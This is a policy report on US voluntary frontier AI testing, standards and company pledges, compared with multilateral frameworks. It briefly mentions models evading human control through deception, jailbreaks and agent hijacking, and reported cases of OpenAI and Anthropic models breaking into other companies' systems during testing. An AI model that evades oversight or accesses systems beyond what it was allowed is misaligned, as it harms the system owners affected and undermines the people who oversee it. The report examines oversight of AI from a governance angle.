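# Voluntary, security-focused AI policy in the United States compared with multilateral frameworks

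## What voluntary, security-focused AI policy means

Since 2025, the US federal government has mainly taken a voluntary, security-focused approach to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government scientists test these models under agreements that companies may decline, agencies write technical standards that nobody has to adopt, and companies make public pledges. The testers look mostly for national security risks: whether a model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether a rival state could steal or exploit it.

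Other governments have focused more on multilateral frameworks (arrangements open to many states). The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a treaty on AI. The G7 group of large democracies has a code of conduct for developers. The Trump administration opposes adding more of these frameworks. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

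It is tempting to sum up the disagreement as "voluntary versus multilateral". That runs together several questions with independent answers.

### Three separate questions

A measure is voluntary if a company or state may decline or leave it without legal penalty, and binding if a breach has legal consequences. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing center, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. Every major US frontier developer was then participating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but each joined by choice.

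Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 requires federal agencies to design a review process that developers are free to ignore. Under its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that part of the order cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing. A government with a voluntary programme can still use compulsion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the order with the same administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

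Measures also differ in how many states take part. A measure can be national, multilateral, or limited to a security coalition, a small group of chosen partner states such as the technology and supply-chain grouping Pax Silica. The Trump administration's main strategy document, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI policy texts as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), favours coalitions. It recommends "plurilateral controls", which a limited set of states agree on, so that the United States need not rely solely on treaty bodies.

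The number of states that adopt a policy does not determine whether it is legally binding. The G7 code is multilateral, but companies follow it voluntarily, while US export controls on advanced chips are national and carry penalties for companies that violate them.

"Security-focused" describes which risks the policy covers. When the Commerce Department redefined the testing center's job in 2025, it told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). A broader policy would also cover discrimination, privacy, the treatment of workers, or loss of control, in which an AI system escapes the oversight of the people who run it.

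Loss of control is hard to classify. Some people count it as a security risk, and the Commerce Department introduces its examples of such risks with "such as", so the category could include it. The Action Plan also supports research on AI control, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. But the center's list of priority risks does not name it, so this section groups it with the wider concerns.

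The table gives an example of each combination. It omits coalitions because they fall between the national and multilateral rows. Some examples predate the current debate or concern weapons and exports in general, because some combinations have no example in AI policy alone.

| | Security risks only | Rights, discrimination or loss of control as well |
|---|---|---|
| National, voluntary | The testing agreements of May 2026 | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI |
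| National, binding | US export controls on advanced chips | The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 (2023 to 2025) |
| Multilateral, voluntary | The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate export controls on goods with civilian and military uses | The G7 code of conduct |
| Multilateral, binding | The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons and not AI models as such | The Council of Europe's AI convention |

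The usual comparison is between US policy, which is voluntary, national and focused on security, and binding multilateral agreements on other subjects. These differ in legal force, membership and subject, so if one works better, the comparison alone doesn't show which difference was responsible. Someone who wants the US government alone to run binding tests for weapons risks disagrees with current US policy only on legal force, while someone who wants a treaty on discrimination disagrees with it on all three.

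### Complement and substitute, in two senses

Much of the argument is about whether voluntary national measures replace or support binding or multilateral ones. Economists call goods that replace each other substitutes (butter and margarine) and goods that are used together complements (printers and ink). Each term has two distinct senses when applied to policies.

The functional sense concerns what a measure does. Suppose government chemists, working under a voluntary agreement, find that a model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, and the developer fixes it before release. In that case, a law requiring the same test would have added little, so the agreement was a functional substitute for the law. It stops being one as soon as a developer with a dangerous model declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of such gaps in the 2026 order's coverage if major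 developers stay out.

A functional complement, by contrast, makes another measure work better. For example, under Executive Order 14110, companies had a legal duty to report the results of certain safety tests, and the order required NIST to write guidance on how to run such tests. Without a shared method, the government could not have compared the reports.

In the political sense, a voluntary measure complements a binding one if it makes the binding one more likely to pass. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes how this might happen: the testing center cannot issue regulations, but its evaluations could prompt other bodies to write some, particularly if the evaluations expose risks that existing regulators can address. The Action Plan itself recommends that regulators explore, over time, how to use evaluations when they apply existing law.

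Voluntary measures can also make a law less likely, because lawmakers who see every large developer already submitting to tests may conclude that they don't need to pass one. The voluntary measure is then a political substitute for the law, even if it is less effective than the law would have been.

So a measure can be a complement in one sense and a substitute in the other. Voluntary testing might produce the methods that an international inspectorate would need, and in doing so remove the urgency that would have led states to create one. The Commerce Department assigned the testing center both to develop ways to measure dangerous capabilities, which any regulator could use, and to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Proof that the tests find real problems would therefore not show whether they make binding rules more likely,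 and a failed bill would not show that the tests were useless.

### From Executive Order 14110 to the AI Action Plan

Federal policy on frontier models was not purely voluntary at first. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). The first of its eight principles was safety and security. Others covered support for workers, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, and the last committed the government to promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors".

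Most of the order instructed federal agencies. Its main demand on developers was in section 4.2, which concerned "dual-use foundation models": large, general models that perform well, or that somebody could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
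- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, against many kinds of target;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

The third example is why the table places this duty among the wider measures, although most of its content was about security.

A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to keep the government informed about its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until NIST produced its guidance, this requirement covered any tests the company had already run on biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

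Since nobody could say precisely which models met the definition, the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. The reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second had to report them as well.

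Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. The reporting requirements were narrow, and the law firm Covington expected in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that they might not affect most AI systems. Section 4.2 required companies to report information but gave the Commerce Secretary no power to block a release, so a company could report an alarming test result and still publish the model without breaching that section.

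President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) lists it among dozens of revocations. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. In a later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), he described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Section 4.2 demanded little, so that phrase better describes what the administration feared would follow than the duty itself. The Action Plan says more carefully that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

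The revocation removed the legal basis for compulsory reporting, but voluntary testing continued under Trump. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their first agreements with the government in 2024, under Biden, when companies were required to report and also invited to be tested.

His administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm McDermott describes the plan's contents as nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025). The plan asks the testing center to evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers. The reasoning is that American models are ahead, so the dangers they show now preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. The plan also tells NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its Risk Management Framework, which narrows one of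 the broader voluntary instruments in the table.

The plan objects that too many efforts by international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G7, have promoted burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. Because this criticism covers non-binding codes as well as regulation, the administration objects to more than the legal force of multilateral frameworks.

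The plan also includes compulsory measures. It calls for strong export controls, and for tariffs and other pressure on allies that undercut them. It would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and would enforce this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Its preference for voluntary measures is strongest for the development and release of American models.

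### The testing center's changing name

The Biden administration set up the testing center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. By May 2025 the new administration was preparing to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Axios' source had seen a draft press release that left the center's responsibilities largely unchanged. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reported.

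Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but he then told the center to work on national security. Its tasks included voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of rivals' AI systems for back doors and foreign influence. Tom's Hardware judged that the core work had stayed much the same despite the rhetoric, while the Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. Both can be right, because Biden's order had already focused frontier testing on weapons and cyberattacks, and much of the policy around that testing was later dropped.

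NIST still works on some topics beyond security. Its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 outside organisations, also dropped "safety" from its name in May 2026, but one of its six task groups is on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

The center still had no permanent legal standing that spring, so an administration could reshape it without asking Congress. A June bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish it in statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

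In the latest change, on 29 September 2026, Trump ordered executive agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that the order, Executive Order 14434, covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI and does not change older documents. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

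A change in who runs the center may matter more than its new name. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

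## How the US government tests frontier models by agreement

The federal government now has two ways to test a frontier model before its release, both voluntary for the developer. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with individual developers. Executive Order 14409 added a second review in June 2026, which is led by security agencies and covers only a model's hacking ability.

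### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, on 29 August 2024, according to a timeline on the wiki EA Crux Project. They agreed to give the center access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, the center had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

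Testing by agreement was almost two years old by the time of the May agreements, but Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

Under the agreements, the center evaluates models before and after their release and does research with the companies. In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet available to the public. The figure is hard to interpret because NIST did not break it down by company, type of risk or result, and did not make clear how many of the evaluations took place before release.

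NIST's announcement also does not define "access." A company might give testers a model's weights, which would let them retrain the model and see how the modified version behaves. Or it might let them query a copy on its own servers, which would show them only how that copy behaves.

Developers often give government testers a version of a model with reduced or removed safeguards. A commercial model will usually refuse to write an attack on a hospital's network, so testers learn more about its safeguards than about whether it could write the attack. The government also needs to know about the underlying ability, because users keep finding prompts that get around refusals (jailbreaks), and anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Testing without safeguards overstates the danger from the product as sold, so testers who want to judge the product must also test the ordinary version.

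Some tests need secret knowledge, and a question that checks whether a model knows a particular step in building a weapon can reveal that step. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. They pass feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of specialists that the center convenes from several agencies. The center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the classified work presumably relies heavily on these other agencies.

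When testers find a problem, the developer decides what to do about it. NIST describes the results as "voluntary product improvements".

### What the center publishes

Little of the center's work on American models is public. In November 2024, under Biden, the center and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the EA Crux Project. Under Trump, the center's detailed public assessments have covered Chinese models. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025.

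The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. In its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and its cyber abilities to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about four months older.

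The center also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. According to NIST's summary (2026), the model may be more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against jailbreaks and against agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes over an AI agent by planting instructions in material it reads. But people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still bypass its safeguards.

The GLM-5.2 report compares GLM-5.2 with American models and finds it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. It does not include what the government found when it tested American models before release.

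Access and confidentiality explain part of this imbalance. The center can test publicly downloadable models without anyone's permission and publish the results without breaching confidentiality, whereas unreleased American models are trade secrets shared in confidence. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for not publishing results on American models already on sale, especially since the center's mandate covers both American and foreign systems.

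In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's sources said White House officials had also told the center to take down its announcement of the May agreements.

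NIST nevertheless released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, so the halt was either shorter or narrower than those sources suggested. The center seems to have published little since. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing its reports. In late November the latest news item on the center's NIST page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment, although Z.ai had announced a successor to that model in August.

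### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The order's testing provisions are all in section 3, which gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the review. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge. The NSA is the military's electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. They must consult NIST, which has no other role, and the order does not mention the testing center, according to the text in the Federal Register. The Journal reported that some administration officials thought the order had told a new group to do work the center was already doing.

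Paragraph (a) covers the benchmark, a set of tests that gives each model a comparable score. Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company could therefore spend months training a model without knowing what result would bring it under the order.

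Under paragraph (a), the Director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. It directly follows the clause about the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, to the decision on each model, or to both.

Because the benchmark measures only cyber ability, the order would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The government would have to rely on the center's agreements to test such a model before release.

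Paragraph (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lists three things that developers "would be able to" do:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure;
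- work with the government to choose the trusted partners, which get early access in order to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

In the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks or months before the public does. Many accounts get this wrong. *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, an AFP report in The Standard, describes a review 30 days before public release, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* gives the same impression. The confusion may come from an earlier draft, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, described as having companies share models at least 90 days before public release. The final text also changed the minimum ("at least") to a maximum ("up to"), so a developer who allows a single day still meets its terms.

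Paragraph (c) prevents section 3 from being read as authority for mandatory licensing, but it does not ban licensing. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and Congress could still pass a licensing law. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer who believed officials were running a licensing scheme in practice could not sue under paragraph (c) alone.

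### A worked example

Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, is training a model called Tarn 4. The dates are also fictional. The table follows the order's text and assumes that Tarn cooperates throughout.

| Date | What happens | What Tarn may decline to do |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Tarn's own tests show that the model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Tarn asks the government whether it is covered. | Ask at all |
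| 25 January | Government testers run the classified benchmark, and the NSA Director designates Tarn 4 a covered frontier model. | Supply the model for the benchmark |
| 1 February | Tarn gives the government access for the full 30 days. | Give access, or give more than a few days |
| 17 February | Tarn and the government choose a power company, a bank and a hospital group as trusted partners. | Involve the government in the choice |
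| 24 February | Testers report that Tarn 4 can take over a common type of water-pump controller. Tarn adds a safeguard. | Change the model |
| 3 March | The trusted partners get the model and start looking for flaws in their own systems. | Have a partner stage |
| 14 April | Tarn releases the model to the public. | Delay the release if officials object |

The government gets full access 72 days before the public. If the 30 days ran before public release, as many accounts describe, access would start on 15 March, and government testers would be looking for dangers in a model that three trusted partners had already been using for 12 days.

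The order doesn't specify when the 30 days would start if Tarn skipped the partner stage and released the model directly to the public, because there would be no partner release to count back from. It also doesn't specify whether the days spent on the benchmark in January count towards the 30.

Tarn may decline at every step without breaking a law, but declining carries risks. Industry executives think bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged after release, according to the Wall Street Journal's Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration finished the framework. An unnamed source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The pressure is much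 stronger for a company that sells to federal agencies or needs their goodwill than for one that doesn't.

### The framework of August 2026

On Monday 3 August 2026, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use. The announcement came days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing.

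The next day, White House staff went through the framework with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The White House announced no agreements afterwards (*White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, Campus Technology, 2026), so it is unclear how firmly the companies committed.

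The administration does not plan to publish the framework. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, but the official said the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Outsiders therefore rely on unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. Ramkumar's sources tied the definition to performance on hacking benchmarks. They expected it to cover the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not those from Meta and SpaceX, which now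 makes Grok.

The framework adds a requirement that a model be closed-source. The order's definition depends only on cyber capability, so the framework covers fewer models than the order would have allowed. Open models are exempt, and the framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) described the exemption as applying "at least for now".

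Nolan reports that companies should submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and that officials from several bodies, rather than a single agency, will run the review. The government learns more about what the public will get by testing a nearly finished model. But the developer has less time to fix serious problems, since by then the launch date is usually set and the expensive part of training is over.

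Axios reported that during the review the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would cover internal deployment, a company's use of its own unreleased models, which earlier proposals often missed. But the order calls for insider-risk rules on the government's access, so the word could also refer to government staff, and there is no way to tell without the framework's text.

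### Objections to the secrecy

The decision not to publish the framework drew objections from groups that otherwise disagree about AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants a civilian agency that people can question to do the job. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of groups from left and right was still asking for publication.

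Stan adds that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This gives the biggest companies a practical advantage in scheduling launches, because they know the rules and their smaller rivals do not.

Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to justify than keeping the framework secret. If the test tasks were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and hackers might learn from them which weaknesses worry the government most. Neither reason applies to the framework's rules about how long a review lasts or who may see the model.

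### The NSA's double role and the choice of partners

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. With no outside check, nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models through without review, and one set too low would delay harmless ones. Because the threshold is classified, the public could not easily detect either error.

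The Director has to consult other officials, and several agencies develop the benchmark together. Supporters of the order can point out that this brings in other opinions, but all of them come from inside the executive branch.

Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These are research organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for a government sponsor. They have secure buildings and relevant staff, and they take no money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts. Those contracts also limit the proposal, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department and the assessors would therefore not be entirely independent of the agency whose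 work they were checking.

Liu also objects that there are no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful hacking model six weeks before everyone else can find and repair its own weak points first, while a competitor without access has to wait. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The order states the purpose of early access, and a separate section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with cyber defence. But a particular hospital still cannot tell from the stated purpose whether it qualifies for early access.

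It is also unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The White House and the European Union declined to comment when Axios asked, and the United Kingdom did not respond (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). If allies could qualify, they could use the framework to protect their own infrastructure before a model's general release. Otherwise, they would depend on their own arrangements with the developers.

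### Gaps in coverage

Developers could refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service identifies two other ways the review could miss dangers: the criteria for covered models could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The reported exemption for open models narrows the criteria, and the evidence on Chinese models suggests that this matters. No US agency had a role when Z.ai decided in August 2026 to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would strengthen its controls before the release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

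Responding to this criticism in Axios, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework depends on developers' cooperation and so "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are Chinese open models. A Chinese company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA, but the center can still test the model once it is public, as it did with GLM-5.2.

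His reply does not cover open models from American companies such as Nvidia, which could submit them just as OpenAI submits its closed ones. Pre-release testing is arguably more useful for open models, because a developer can withdraw or patch a closed model but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The exemption is likely due to competition with China, according to AFP's report in The Standard. If so, the administration accepted a gap in security coverage to avoid slowing down American open models.

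Nolan reports that some open-model developers are also unhappy with the exemption because they worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, thinks the deeper problem is that the United States has no predictable, statutory process for evaluating frontier models. He wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models only "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies. His objection applies even if every developer cooperates, because officials wrote the framework in two months without publishing it and can rewrite it just as quickly.

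### The center and the White House

The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to AP. In April 2026 the White House asked the center's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he took the job. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

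In November, two former government officials told AP that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House seems to have been involved earlier. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the center jointly with him, a senior Commerce Department official told The Information, whose report CNA carried. But the Journal's sources said in June that some officials were annoyed that Cairncross was extending his influence over model evaluation.

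Critics told AP they feared that the White House might politicise decisions on issues such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, or have the center's findings altered or toned down to suit the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, and neglecting consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the testing center more prominence, which even an independent tester needs to influence decisions, and perhaps more money.

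AP's story gives no example of the White House changing a finding. That is only weak reassurance, because the center has stopped publishing, so an outsider would have nothing to compare. Regular publication would make interference easier to detect, no matter who the staff reported to.

OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the center's sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI may also have a commercial reason to prefer the center. Analysts told the Journal that developers might have to change their release plans if they feared that national security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release.

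## Standards, company pledges and the compulsory powers behind them

The technical standards and company pledges that accompany the testing do not themselves impose penalties, but they can gain legal force when a customer writes them into a contract or a court uses them to judge a company's conduct. The federal government also has compulsory powers over AI developers, and in 2026 it used some of them against a company that was already taking part in its tests.

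### How NIST writes a standard

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked the public for information, held workshops and published drafts for comment, then released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST can't make companies adopt its guidance, so it consults them at length because they are more likely to use a document they helped to write.

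The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to rank emergency patients by urgency would put somebody in charge of the risks (govern), work out how a wrong ranking could hurt a patient (map), compare the software's rankings with those of experienced doctors (measure), and then decide whether to use the software, change it or drop it (manage). The framework sets no pass mark, so a hospital could follow every step and still accept a high error rate. Following it shows that the hospital considered the risk, but not that the risk is low.

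NIST wrote the framework before AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, came into wide use. In February 2026 its testing center launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative supports industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. A bank that gets a payment request from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do. As with the earlier framework, NIST began by asking for comments.

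### How guidance becomes an obligation

Government purchasing is the most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding. NIST's Special Publication 800-171 lists ways to protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers. It is guidance, but Defense Department contracts require it, so a contractor that ignores it can lose the work, and one that falsely claims to comply can face a fraud case. In spring 2026, California's governor ordered a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. It covers only state suppliers, but the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) cites it as an example of how a standard adopted for one purpose can set expectations across a market.

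Private companies can do the same thing. A bank that follows NIST's framework may require its software suppliers to follow it too. If a supplier agrees and then doesn't follow it, the bank can sue for breach of contract. An insurer that covers a hospital against AI errors can ask whether the hospital follows the framework, and charge more if it doesn't.

In a negligence case, the judge or jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, and may compare its conduct with a published standard. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to "harden into de facto standards of care", though for AI this is still largely a prediction. A company that followed a standard could still lose. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for lost cargo because their boats lacked working radios, even though most tug owners did not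 supply them.

A legislature can also attach a legal benefit to a voluntary standard. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

International standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a standard for managing AI systems with the International Electrotechnical Commission in 2023. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards. A method that American companies persuade ISO to adopt could therefore end up in the law of countries that had no part in writing it. The EU's harmonised standards have a more formal link to law. These links to law help explain why an administration that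 rejects global governance of AI still wants influence in international standards bodies.

All of these routes work better when the text is specific. A court can determine whether a supplier encrypted its files as a contract required, but it would have much more difficulty deciding whether the supplier maintained "robust internal controls."

### The White House Accord

That phrase comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. These are the same companies that had testing agreements in May, except that Meta and Nvidia are new and Microsoft is missing.

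The wording, most of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They must also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
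2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the teams and the auditors and ensures that the company acts on them.

Besides the priority risks on the testing center's list, the first layer covers models that break into systems without being asked. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed such break-ins that summer.

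The Accord leaves most practical questions to the companies. It neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The audit clause also doesn't require the auditor to report to the government or the public. A company could claim to have kept the promise whether it hired specialists to examine its unreleased models for months or an accounting firm to confirm that its written procedures existed.

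The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which might fill some of these gaps. They also accepted that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the Accord's controls do not appear to apply to the wider AI industry.

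The promises could still affect companies in court. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, argues that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. For example, if six leading developers pay for outside audits, a seventh may struggle to justify to a jury its decision not to.

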